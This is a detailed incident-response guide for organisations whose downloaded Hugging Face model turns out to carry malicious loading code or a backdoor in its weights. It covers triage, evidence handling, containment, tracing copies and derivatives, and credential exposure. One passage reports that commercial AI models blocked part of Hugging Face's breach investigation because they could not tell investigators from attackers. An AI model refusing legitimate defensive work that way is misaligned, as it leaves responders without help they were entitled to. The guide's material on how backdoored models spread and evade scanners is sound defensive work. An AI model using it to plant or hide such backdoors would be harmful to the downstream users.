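Returning to an earlier version is the obvious first choice for the chat model itself, and the other two AI guides also suggest it. Retraining is less straightforward. The problem lay in B, so the data behind the firm's support adapter may have been fine all along. Training on the same verified data would help only if the firm started from clean weights, and OWASP doesn't specify the starting point. A firm shouldn't assume that training on good data removes a backdoor from bad weights.

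When a supplier offers a repaired version, OWASP advises checking its signature or checksum, comparing its behaviour with a known baseline and scanning it for malicious code. Checking the signature or checksum doesn't help much if an attacker controls the publisher's account and signing keys, and the comparison can miss a backdoor if nothing in the tests triggers it. The scan is useful but mostly covers code. OWASP also recommends asking the supplier for a written statement that closes the incident. A company with a contract may well provide one, but the owner of a hub repository may be anonymous or no longer reachable.

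OWASP says that organizations using a model through an API should reassess every output from the period of compromise and check the outputs again by other means, such as another provider's model. This is one of its most useful instructions, but it is in the chapter on outside model providers, which the example firm might skip because it runs B itself. The instruction applies directly to the replies on which the firm trained its classifier and to any answers that customers have already acted on.

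### Notice

All the guides leave the detailed duties to law and contract. Nelson and colleagues advise notifying affected third parties as regulations, laws and contracts require. OWASP's chapter on model providers tells organizations to review what they owe downstream customers and to ask lawyers whether they must inform users or regulators. The Coalition for Secure AI lists several reporting laws and also recommends getting legal advice.

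The coalition divides responsibility between providers, such as the developers of base models, and consumers, who build applications. Providers are responsible for the model's soundness, and consumers for monitoring and incident detection. The example firm is a consumer of B, but it became a provider when it shipped the 4-bit copy to customers. The division doesn't settle who should warn those customers, but in practice the firm has to, because B's publisher probably doesn't know they exist.

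### NIST's plans

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, partly to find gaps in existing guidance. In their workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon asked whether current guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents are different from other incidents. They proposed two lines of work, one to update incident response for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real incidents would justify new guidance. The malicious models found on Hugging Face are reasonable candidates, but NIST would have little evidence to base guidance on without an account from an organization that had to clean up after one.

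NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a separate document that applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, may arrive sooner. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. As the National Law Review interprets the draft, organizations should extend supply-chain risk management to models and data, and include key suppliers in incident planning. That helps more when the firm has a contract with the supplier than when the model came from an unknown publisher on a model hub. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that a NIST manager expected the profile to appear that summer, along with guidance on security controls for particular kinds of AI system.

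The definition of an attack on AI in Raunak and Cihon's slides could matter more for derivatives. It comes from a playbook by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and covers the AI system itself and "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system". Read broadly, this would include the example firm's classifier, because the support assistant wrote its training data. If NIST keeps this wording, its update will need to tell responders how to find such systems and what to do with them.

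## What should be done in the first hours after a report?

The first report of a compromised model is often incomplete, but responders have to act on it anyway. In the first hours, they need to find out whether the report concerns their organization, save the evidence, and make sure nothing loads the model again. Most of this work can start before anyone has confirmed the attack.

### How the news arrives

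An organization may hear about a compromised model from the hub, a scanner, an advisory database or the researchers who found it. In the 2026 cases described earlier, the researchers' posts contained most of the useful detail.

These posts can change within hours. HiddenLayer first published its post about the fake Privacy Filter on the afternoon of 7 May, while the repository was still online, and advised only people who had cloned it. After the repository was removed, HiddenLayer updated the post to extend the advice to other repositories listed in a table. Both versions carry the same date, so it makes sense to save a copy of each and check the page again over the next few days.

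Posts also differ in what they let a reader check. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* lists the repository, the uploader, the attacker's server and the exact size of the malicious file, but no hash for the file or any of the twelve commits. Anyone who had renamed the file would have had to search for it by size and then inspect the contents.

The first sign of a compromised model is sometimes a build script that can no longer download it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends having established channels for internal reports, user complaints and suppliers' alerts. Engineers should report failed downloads of approved models through the same channels, because switching to a mirror without reporting the failure may restore the compromised model and hide the warning sign.

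### CVE and OSV identifiers

CVE is the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, general-purpose malicious code does not count as a vulnerability, but a product that someone has modified to make it malicious may. So lqc_model would probably not qualify, because it never contained a real model. The example firm's revision B might, because revision A of the same model was harmless. The rules also forbid refusing a CVE identifier merely because the product is an AI system.

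The 2026 records described in this section cover the software that loads models. For example, the CVE Program's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes a flaw in transformers 5.2.0 that lets an attacker's repository run code during loading. Such a record helps a responder work out which machines were vulnerable, but it doesn't identify the malicious models.

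An identifier would probably arrive too late for the first day anyway. Once an attack is public, the organization with the first right to assign an identifier has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't answer, a supervising body has up to 72 more hours to get one assigned. Assignment can therefore take six days even if everyone meets the deadlines, and the full record may take up to three more days.

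OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, also lists malicious packages, under identifiers beginning with "MAL-". According to *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026), most malicious packages are classified within three days. The reports come from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, whose collection accepts only packages from ecosystems that OSV supports. An April 2026 list, pkg.go.dev's *osvconstants* (2026), has 48 of these ecosystems. It includes PyPI, the main site for Python packages, but no model hub, so a Hugging Face model could not have received a "MAL-" identifier at that time.

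A responder should still search OSV for every package installed alongside the model, because a model's code often needs other Python packages. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-6489* records a malicious PyPI package called extra-huggingface and gives hashes of its files.

A model's absence from CVE and OSV is no evidence that it is safe. Security vendors fill part of this gap. Socket began experimental malware scanning of Hugging Face models in October 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem*). Mend assigns its own identifiers to malicious packages, usually with no link to a CVE (Mend, *Risks in AI Models*). Other vendors' tools may not recognize these identifiers, so a firm should identify the model in its own records by repository and commit hash.

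### Triage

Triage means deciding quickly whether a report applies and how serious it is. For a model it takes four steps.

To check whether the firm has the compromised revision, the responder compares the reported commit hash with the one recorded at download. Hugging Face's standard download tool keeps each revision in a folder named after its commit hash. If someone has copied the files elsewhere, the responder has to compare the hashes of individual files. A matching weights file doesn't prove that the firm has the bad revision, since two revisions may have identical weights but different Python code. A converted or fine-tuned copy may still come from the bad revision even if its hashes don't match.

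The quickest way to decide which case applies is to compare the suspect revision with the last trusted one, file by file, without loading either.

| What the responder finds | Likely case | Machines that loaded it |
|---|---|---|
| A new or changed Python file, pickle file or code-triggering setting | Malicious code | Treat as compromised |
| Changes only to the weights or chat template | Backdoor | Probably clean, but the answers are suspect |
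| Unexplained changes across the publisher's models, or a local copy that differs from the hub's copy of the same revision | Hijacked account, or tampered mirror or cache | Depends on which files changed |
| A missing repository and no report of an attack | Withdrawal for an unknown reason | Keep the model from loading until someone explains |

Several rows can apply at once, as they do for revision B. The responder should then follow the strictest one.

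**Responders should find out whether anyone loaded the model.** Service logs show when a program started and may show which model it opened. Responders can also check the folder `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`, where the transformers library puts Python code from model repositories. Code in the folder may never have run, because software that doesn't check for permission first can save code there without running it. Kemerer (2026), in a note for the CERT Coordination Center about a flaw in one of the library's loading functions, recommends that software make this check before it fetches or writes anything. An empty folder is also weak evidence, because containers often lose such files when they stop.

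Before anyone upgrades transformers, the responder should also record which version each machine has, because the configuration-file flaw described earlier affects only some versions. If the logs don't show whether a machine loaded the model, it is safer to assume it did.

**Responders should list what the model could reach.** A rough list is enough for now, but it should cover the environment variables, the files the user's account could read, any cloud permissions attached to the machine, and the internal systems the machine could connect to.

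### What a scanner result is worth

Scanning the model may not settle whether it is compromised, because there is little good data on how often model scanners are wrong. The Next Web (2026) reports that a scanner from JFrog eliminated 96% of false positives in Hugging Face's detection of malicious models. That figure probably came from JFrog, and it doesn't show how many malicious models the scanner misses.

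The reduction would still be valuable if accurate. In JFrog's 2024 count, about ten of the roughly 100 flagged models were truly malicious. Cutting the other 90 by 96% would leave about four, so nearly three-quarters of alarms would be correct instead of one in ten. This calculation counts researchers' harmless demonstrations as false alarms, which is debatable because those models did do something hidden.

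Evidence that scanners miss malicious models comes only from individual cases, such as lqc_model and the two models that ReversingLabs found. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live GGUF files with the trojan. Researchers tend to write about the models that scanners missed, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common misses are.

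A simple calculation shows how little a clean scan should reassure anyone. Suppose the responder thinks a detailed report of malicious code is 80% likely to be true, and the scanner catches half of such attacks and never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the probability that the report is true is:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

The scan lowered the estimate only from 80% to 67%. If the report concerns a backdoor in the weights, a scanner that looks only for malicious code should not change the estimate at all.

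### Saving the evidence

A responder has to save evidence before cleaning anything, and preferably before the hub disables the repository, because its files and history may then no longer be available. Without them, the firm can't show what changed between revisions or check whether an advisory named the right one. Kemerer advises users to inspect or clear the modules folder, which is sensible maintenance, but clearing it during an incident could remove the only sign that a laptop fetched the attacker's code.

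Some evidence disappears on its own. A computer's memory is lost when it shuts down, and many systems overwrite their logs after a few days, so someone should switch off automatic log deletion early on. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends keeping the prompts, settings and raw responses, because a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, even to the same input.

A safe copy takes some care:

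1. Use an isolated machine with no passwords or keys on it to download the whole repository, including its history and the last trusted revision.
2. Copy the files as ordinary data. Nobody should open them with a machine-learning library, because loading them may run the attacker's code.
3. Disconnect each affected machine from the network, then copy its memory, disk, logs and modules folder before shutting it down.
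4. Calculate a SHA-256 hash for every file and store the list separately, so that any later change to the copy will show.
5. Put everything in an encrypted archive in storage that prevents changes, well away from the model registry. The encryption matters because a copy of a machine's memory may contain passwords.
6. Record who made the copy, when and from where, and everyone who handles it afterwards. Analysts should work on duplicates only.

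Responders should consider the risks before sending evidence to outside services. When Hugging Face investigated its July breach, commercial AI models blocked part of the analysis because they could not reliably distinguish an investigator from an attacker. SecurityBuzz's *Open Secure AI Alliance Targets Security Risks Exposed by Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may also target AI analysis tools, and suggests running these tools in isolation.

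### Containment

Containment works best in roughly this order, although different people can carry out several steps at once:

1. **Block downloads.** The firm should block the whole repository, not just the bad revision. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that developers can fetch a model using only the names of its author and the model. Such a request normally gets the current version, whichever that is. The machine that collects evidence needs an exception.
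2. **Revoke the approval in the internal registry.** This stops staff and programs from fetching the firm's own copy.
3. **Deny the file hashes.** A rule based on hashes also catches copies that someone has renamed or fetched from another site. It should list only files that were new or changed in the bad revision. Revisions often have many files in common, and a rule that covers all of them could block the clean version too.
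4. **Stop the running services**, after saving their logs and memory.
5. **Prevent automatic restarts and downloads.** Many systems restart a failed service within seconds, and start-up scripts may fetch a model again. Scheduled training jobs can do the same. If a container image includes the model, it can reload the model with no download at all, so the firm has to block the image as well.
6. **Switch to a fallback.** This might be human staff, an earlier model or a simpler program.

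Revoking a model's approval does not affect a service that is already running it. The service fetched the model and read the weights into memory when it started, and it doesn't need to contact the registry again until it restarts. It may keep working after someone deletes the model from disk, because Linux lets a program keep using a deleted file that it still has open. The model may therefore still be in use when its registry page shows "blocked", so the responder has to list the running services and check what each one has loaded.

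### What a model signature proves

Some publishers sign their models by calculating a hash of the files and signing it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these files and that the files haven't changed since, but it doesn't prove that they are safe. If an attacker signs a compromised model with the publisher's key, or the publisher signs one without noticing, the signature is still valid. It stays valid after the compromise is discovered because the files haven't changed.

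This is why a firm needs a separate rule to deny a bad model. It should allow a model to load only if:

- the signature is valid
- the firm trusts the signer
- none of the model's files is on the deny list.

The firm could instead stop trusting the publisher's key. This would be right if an attacker had stolen the key, but it would also block every good model signed with it, including the revision the firm might want to restore.

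OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) recommends introducing signatures in stages, starting with basic checks for unauthorized changes, then adding records of lineage, and finally policy controls. A firm at the first stage may therefore be able to verify a signature but have no automatic way to refuse a validly signed model.

Signatures are still useful in triage. If the local copy fails the check and the hub's copy passes, someone has probably altered the local files or the download was faulty. If both pass, the responder can mostly rule out a tampered cache, but not a hijacked publisher.

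### Stopping at once or waiting

The first three containment steps take little effort and are easy to reverse, so a firm should take them as soon as a report looks credible. Stopping a service is a harder decision. If the report turns out to be false, the firm has interrupted its business unnecessarily, and staff may take the next alarm less seriously. But waiting when the report is true gives the attacker more time to use the stolen keys, and people may act on more bad answers.

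A rough calculation can help the firm decide whether to stop using the model immediately. Let c be the harm from one hour without the service, h the extra harm from running a compromised model for another hour, and p the probability that the report is true. Waiting an hour avoids c but adds an expected harm of p × h, so the firm should stop immediately if p > c / h.

Suppose having people do the support assistant's work would cost the example firm $400 an hour. If B is malicious, each hour of delay might cost $5,000, mainly because the firm can't safely replace the stolen keys until B stops. The threshold for stopping B is then a 400 / 5,000, or 8%, chance that it is malicious, so even a fairly doubtful report would be enough to justify stopping it.

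By the same numbers, the firm shouldn't wait for a scan. If the report is 80% likely to be true before the scan, the scanner would have to catch about 98% of such attacks for a clean result to lower that probability below 8%. Nobody has shown that any model scanner is that good.

The answer can differ when the harm is smaller or the service is critical. A hospital might reasonably keep a system running, with a person checking each answer, if switching it off would put patients at risk. But waiting is useful only if the firm expects to learn something in the meantime. It should decide in advance what it is waiting for and when it will stop the service regardless. The estimates of h will be rough, so the firm should not treat a result near the threshold as precise.

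### The example firm's first day

On 10 April an analyst at the example firm reads a security company's post about revision B. The post gives the commit hash and describes the code that steals environment variables. The security company also claims that the weights contain a backdoor, which the firm cannot check that day.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The analyst saves the post and searches the internal registry | The commit hash matches |
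| 09:25 | Staff block the repository, revoke B's approval and deny its changed files | No new copies of B |
| 09:40 | An isolated machine downloads A, B and the repository's history | The firm can compare the revisions |
| 10:00 | Engineers disconnect the training server, copy its memory and disk, and shut it down | B stops there |
| 10:20 | Support staff take over from the assistant, and engineers save evidence and stop both production services | B no longer runs in production |
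| 10:45 | Engineers block both container images and cancel scheduled training jobs | No restart can load B |
| 11:30 | The security team contacts the owners of six laptops listed in the download log | Five respond, three of whom had loaded B |
| 13:00 | Staff start replacing credentials on the stopped machines | New keys are safe from B |
| 15:00 | The hub disables the repository | The firm already has its own copy |

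Comparing A and B shows a new Python file and different weights. This is enough for the firm to treat every machine that loaded B as compromised and every answer from B as suspect. The engineers can act before the analyst proves what the code does.

The blocks at 09:25 do not affect the two production services, which loaded B days earlier. They keep answering customers for almost another hour, until the engineers stop them. Each service's container image has its own copy of B, so without the block on those images, the services could then have restarted immediately with B.

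The firm leaves the contract-search service off and has staff search contracts by hand for the day. The obvious fallback is revision A, which should work well with the firm's adapter because the firm trained the adapter on it, but the firm still can't be sure that A is clean. Its copy of A matches the hash it recorded on 3 March, but this shows only that the file hasn't changed since then.

Whether to stop ticket triage is a closer decision. It runs on a fine-tune of B rather than an exact copy, and engineers confirm that its image doesn't contain B's Python code. Sorting tickets by hand would cost $300 an hour. The firm guesses that there is a 50% chance the fine-tune kept the backdoor, and that if it did, misdirected tickets would cost $500 an hour. The expected harm is $250 an hour, slightly less than the cost of stopping. The firm keeps the service running but has a person read every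 ticket marked as not urgent. If the backdoor could instead expose customer data, the firm should stop the service.

By evening the firm has accounted for nine of the ten copies. The tenth is on the sixth laptop, which is switched off while its owner travels. The block on downloads won't help, because the laptop already has B, and the rule against B's files won't apply until the laptop connects to the firm's systems. Its owner could load the model before then, so the security team leaves a phone message asking them not to turn the laptop on.

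## How can every copy and derivative be found?

A responder has to run two searches, one for exact copies of the bad revision and one for derivatives. The first search uses hashes, which miss derivatives, so the second depends mainly on records of how staff made each model. It makes sense to look for the exact copies first, because they are easier to find and anyone who loads one may run the attacker's code.

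### Copies in the Hugging Face cache

Programs that download from Hugging Face usually keep the files in a cache, so that they don't have to fetch them again. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes the layout. By default the cache is in `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, with one folder per repository. Each of these has three main parts:

- `snapshots` has a folder for each downloaded revision, with the commit hash as its name.
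- `blobs` contains the files themselves, each named by its hash.
- `refs` records which commit a branch such as "main" pointed to at the last download.

The entries in `snapshots` are normally links to the files in `blobs`. If a file is the same in revisions A and B, the cache stores it once and both snapshots link to it.

A responder can therefore find revision B by looking for a folder with its commit hash, without opening any files. The same search works for transformers, Diffusers, vLLM and recent versions of llama.cpp, which all use this layout. Looking for file hashes in `blobs` is less reliable, because on Windows machines that don't support such links, the cache puts full copies in `snapshots` and leaves `blobs` unused.

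The names in `blobs` are SHA-256 hashes for large files, such as weights, and SHA-1 hashes for small ones, such as B's Python file. Git adds a short header to the file's contents before it calculates the SHA-1 hash, so an ordinary hashing tool gives a different result. Outside the cache, the firm can search more simply with the SHA-256 list it made when it saved the evidence.

The cache may not be in the default folder, because two environment variables, `HF_HOME` and `HF_HUB_CACHE`, can move it. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* also describes a download option, `--local-dir`, that puts the files in an ordinary folder outside the cache. The option also creates a `.cache/huggingface` folder there with information about the download. Searching the whole disk for folders with that name should therefore find most of these copies.

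The command `hf cache ls --revisions` lists the cached revisions on a machine. A laptop's owner can run it while on the phone to the security team, although it checks only one cache at a time. `hf cache verify` doesn't help here because it compares local files with the hub's checksums, and B's files would match.

### Other places to look

A container image is a stack of layers. If one build step adds B and a later step deletes it, B disappears from the running container but remains in the earlier layer. The responder has to unpack and search every layer, including those of old images that no service uses any more.

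**Object storage.** Cloud storage services may keep earlier versions of deleted files. Hashing everything in storage may also take too long. At 500 MB per second, 50 TB would take about 28 hours. It is much quicker to list the file sizes first and hash only the files that are exactly the same size as one of B's. Revision A's files will probably match in size too, but the hashes will distinguish them from B's.

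**Notebooks.** Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, on hosted machines with their own disks. Searching saved notebooks for the repository's name can find code that loaded B even after the machine is gone.

**Local runtimes.** Ollama keeps its models in `~/.ollama/models` on macOS, `/usr/share/ollama/.ollama/models` on Linux and the user's `.ollama\models` folder on Windows, unless the `OLLAMA_MODELS` variable sets another location. On Linux, a copy installed without administrator rights may keep them in the user's home folder instead, according to Ludwig (2026). Ludwig explains that Ollama stores a model's weights, template and licence as separate files named by SHA-256 hash, with a small index file for each model, so a hash search also works in these folders.

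The command `ollama ps` lists the models currently in memory. By default Ollama unloads a model after five minutes, so someone may have used B that morning even if the list is empty. Ollama usually runs GGUF files, so a copy of B there would probably be a conversion whose hash differs from the original's.

Backups need a search as well, or restoring one could bring B back months later.

### Copies that no longer exist

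The firm also needs to identify deleted copies of B, because B's code may have stolen a machine's credentials before the copy was deleted. Staff can delete evidence by accident. The command `hf cache prune` removes every revision that no branch or tag in the cache points to. If the publisher releases a revision C and a laptop downloads it, "main" in the laptop's cache moves to C, and the next routine prune deletes B.

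The cache may still contain a trace after the deletion. During a download, the program creates a lock file with the blob's hash in its name, in a `.locks` folder outside the repository's folder. If the lock file is still there, the machine at least started to download that blob. A missing lock file doesn't rule out a download, since software may remove its locks when it finishes.

Download logs are better evidence. The internal registry's log should show who fetched B from there, but the firm needs its network logs to find downloads made directly from the hub. The download address includes the repository's name, followed by either the commit hash or a branch name. If it gives a branch name such as "main" instead of a hash, the responder has to compare the download time with the repository's history to work out the revision.

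A search of network logs can also miss downloads of the model. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* notes that large files may come from a content delivery network, a separate group of servers, so a search for "huggingface.co" might find only the small files. Many logs also record only the server's name, not the file's, because the connection is encrypted. The responder can look for a request to Hugging Face followed by a transfer of about 16 GB.

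The logs have to go back to the start of the exposure window. If the example firm kept logs for 14 days, on 10 April it would have none from before 27 March, so the first week of B's use would be missing.

Comparing the logs with the disk searches gives a rough idea of how many copies both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one search finds n₁ copies, another finds n₂, and m copies appear in both, then:

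estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The example firm's logs list eight copies: one in the registry, one on the training server and one on each of the six laptops. They omit the two container images because engineers copied B into those directly from the registry's disk. The disk searches find nine copies, all except the one on the travelling employee's laptop. Seven copies appear in both the logs and the searches, so the estimated total is 8 × 9 / 7, or about 10.3, close to the ten the firm knows about.

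The formula assumes that a copy missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other, but a copy on a USB stick could easily escape both.

### Why a hash search misses derivatives

Changing a single bit in a file gives it a completely different hash, so a hash search misses fine-tuned, quantized and merged copies. Converting a safetensors file to GGUF also changes the hash, even if every weight stays the same. OWASP lists a hash mismatch between the repository and the local model as a sign of compromise, but a mismatch is normal for a derivative.

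A responder can find some derivatives by hashing each block of weights separately instead of the whole file. If someone trained only the last few layers of a model, the earlier blocks will still match. This method also finds copies that store the same weights in a different number of files. It doesn't work for the example firm's full fine-tune or its 4-bit copy, because nearly every block has changed.

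### The lineage search

For those, the firm has to follow records of what staff made from what. The search starts from the bad revision:

1. Put the bad revision on a list of items to check.
2. Take an item from the list. Find every model that someone trained, merged, quantized or converted from it, every dataset that contains its outputs, and every service that loads it.
3. Mark each of these as affected, note the kind of link, and add it to the list unless it has been there before.
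4. Add the file hashes of any newly found model to the search for exact copies.
5. If nobody can tell whether a link exists, mark the item as affected but unconfirmed, and add it to the list too.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

Investigators should follow every possible link until someone shows that it doesn't exist, for example with a training log that lists a different starting model. A missing record is not enough to rule a link out. This rule will include some harmless models, but "affected" means only that someone has to examine the item, not that a backdoor has survived further training.

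The search follows links only from a model to whatever staff made from it. The other model in the example firm's merge is not affected, because it does not derive from B.

For the example firm, the search finds ten items:

| Item | Link | Steps from B |
|---|---|---|
| Support adapter | Trained on B | 1 |
| Triage fine-tune | Trained further from B | 1 |
| Support assistant | Loads B with the support adapter | 1 |
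| Contract-search service | Loads B with an adapter trained on A | 1 |
| Ticket-triage service | Loads the fine-tune | 2 |
| 4-bit copy | Quantized from the fine-tune | 2 |
| Merge | Includes the fine-tune | 2 |
| 200,000 replies | Written by the support assistant | 2 |
| Customers' files | Copies of the 4-bit copy | 3 |
| Classifier | Trained on the replies | 3 |

Step 2 has to include services because checking only the training records would miss the contract search service. That service loads B, but the records link its adapter only to A.

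A search that followed only weights would miss the classifier. The firm finds it because the search also covers datasets. The firm should now check where else the 200,000 replies went, since someone may have put them in a test set or used them to train another model.

The firm can't trace copies or derivatives beyond its two customers on its own. Either customer may have converted the 4-bit copy or trained another model from it, so the firm should mark that possibility as unconfirmed until both reply.

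Training scripts, job logs and model settings files are the best places to look for links. An adapter's settings file usually names its base model, but sometimes gives only a folder, such as `/models/chat`. If the example firm kept its current revision in one folder, that folder would have held A until 20 March and B afterwards, so the engineers would need the date of each training run to know which revision it started from.

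### Bills of materials

A bill of materials could spare the firm much of this searching. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe models and datasets and store file hashes. CycloneDX has a field for a component's ancestors. SPDX can record that one item descends from another, or that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

These entries are useful only if staff fill them in precisely. If a bill names the parent but not its revision, the firm can't tell whether a model came from A or B.

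A bill of materials also lists the components of one product, but the responder starts with a bad component and needs to find every product that contains it. The firm therefore has to keep all its bills in one searchable place so it can look for B's hash, or it will have the same trouble as the organizations that couldn't locate Log4j.

### The hub's base-model field

Outsiders may also have made derivatives of B, and the firm's staff may have downloaded one without knowing it came from B. On Hugging Face, publishers can name a model's parent in a base-model field. The hub turns this into a tag that shows the parent's name and how the model was derived from it, such as by fine-tuning. A responder can use these tags to list B's known descendants and compare them with the firm's downloads.

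*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the hub. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants across five generations. Only 18 were derived directly from IBM's model, so a responder who checked only direct descendants would have found 12% of the total. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

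The Granite tree is an extreme case. Across the hub, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a model to its fine-tune, and in 40,922 of them the parent was itself a fine-tune. By these figures, a search that goes only one step from the original models would miss about 21% of the recorded fine-tunes.

The field names the parent's repository but not the revision, so fine-tunes of revisions A and B would have the same tag. The upload date helps a little, because a model uploaded before B existed can't descend from it, but a later model could come from either revision.

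It is also hard to say how often the field is missing or wrong. Laufer and colleagues included only the links that publishers had recorded, so their data can't be used to count the links that publishers left out. Measuring how often the field is missing or wrong would require a sample of models whose real parents were known from another source.

Many links may be missing. A third of the models, about 613,000, had no model card, the descriptive page where publishers normally record a model's parent. Models with no recorded relatives lacked cards far more often than the others. Some of them probably have parents that nobody entered, although others will be original models.

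Publishers also seem to take less care with derivatives. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and 15% of parent–child pairs had different licences. Neither figure measures errors in the base-model field, and a publisher may have changed a licence deliberately. But they suggest that a responder shouldn't clear a model just because it has no tag linking it to B. An attacker could also leave the field blank on purpose.

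### Testing weights for a common origin

If the firm finds an unlabelled 16 GB model on a laptop and nobody remembers making it, its weights may show whether it is related to B.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether one model derives from another. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order has no effect on what the model does. A fine-tune normally keeps its parent's order, while models trained from separate random starting weights have their units in unrelated orders.

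The test works layer by layer:

1. Pair each unit in the first model with the most similar one in the second, so that every unit has exactly one partner.
2. Measure whether the partners are in the same positions.
3. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of getting at least this much agreement if the models were unrelated.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The second step uses a standard rank correlation. With h units in the layer, and a difference of dᵢ between the positions of unit i and its partner:

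r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

If every unit's partner is in the same position, r is 1. For unrelated models it should be close to 0.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama design. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent, while the unrelated pairs that the paper lists for Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

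Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of two unrelated models did. So the firm can't establish the origin of the laptop's model by comparing its answers with B's.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling its units, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to address this. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, which have to move together for the model to keep working properly. The second test pairs up the units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

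The second test also identified every related pair. It still worked after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models of different designs. For instance, it showed which layers Meta had probably taken from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test's p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed as valid p-values should be.

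### Error rates and cost

The number of false matches depends on the threshold. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of identical design on the same data from separate random starts, and compared them four times during training with four different measures. One of the 16 resulting p-values was 0.027, which would count as a match at the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests. If the firm tested 40 unrelated files at that threshold, it should expect two false matches.

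It can avoid them with a far stricter threshold, such as one in a million. It should still miss very few real matches, because related pairs scored below 10⁻⁶⁰ even in a harder comparison across different designs.

The rate of missed relatives is less certain. Finding all 69 related pairs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%, and possibly more, since many of the pairs share a model.

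Checking 40 files against B takes 40 comparisons, while checking every file against every other takes 780. The second test also requires running the models to record how their units respond. For designs without the paired weights, it first requires training substitute layers, which took 30,000 steps in the GPT-2 experiments. An incident team would do best to compare every file with B using the first test, and save the second for models that someone may have disguised.

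### What the tests can't show

A match shows only that two models have a common origin. One may be a fine-tune of the other, or both may come from the same ancestor. This is a problem for the example firm because revisions A and B are almost certainly related, so a harmless fine-tune of A would also match B.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) aims to recover whole family trees from models' weights by first sorting the models into families and then working out which model is the parent of which. It assumes that all the models in a tree have the same architecture and that each has one parent, so it doesn't fit merged models, which have at least two.

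Since the firm has both revisions, it can try a simpler check on its unlabelled file. Let D be the difference between the weights of B and A, and let F be the weights of the unknown model. Then calculate:

s = (F − A) · D / (D · D)

The dot means multiplying corresponding weights and adding the results. An exact copy of A gives 0 and an exact copy of B gives 1. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but if those changes have little to do with the difference between A and B, the result should stay near 0 or 1. This is a rough check, not an established test. It would fail if someone had shuffled the units, and a result near the middle could mean either a merge or a fine-tune whose changes happened to align with the difference between A and B.

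Merges are harder to judge. If the merged models share an ancestor, averaging their weights should leave the units in their usual order, so the tests would probably still find a match. The closest case Zhu and colleagues tested is StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. The first test found the shared parts by comparing individual sets of weights.

Quantized copies should also match once someone converts them back to floating-point numbers, because rounding doesn't change the order of the units. An adapter doesn't contain the layers that the tests compare, so the firm has to rely on the adapter's settings file and training log.

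The tests cannot detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. By that definition, the firm's classifier is independent of B. The firm can connect the two only because someone recorded that the classifier's 200,000 training examples came from the support assistant.

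## Which credentials and machines were exposed when the model was loaded?

Code that runs while a model loads can do anything the program loading it can do. If an engineer loads revision B on a laptop, B's code can open the engineer's files and use any login the engineer has left active, and its requests to other services are indistinguishable from the engineer's own. Elastic says the same of servers, where an attacker's commands may appear to come from a legitimate service account. The responder therefore has to work out what each program that loaded the model could reach, and assume that the attacker has a copy of it all.

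### What the code can reach

The fullest public list of what such code looks for comes from a March 2026 attack in which attackers added a credential stealer to Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports that the stealer searched more than 50 file locations. Most of these locations are also common on machines that run models.

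| Where the model loaded | What its code could probably read |
|---|---|
| Any machine | Environment variables, the saved hub token, SSH keys (files that log a user in to other servers), Git passwords, the history of typed commands |
| Laptop | Also browser cookies and saved passwords, cloud logins, VPN settings |
| Training server | Also keys for stored datasets, and temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service |
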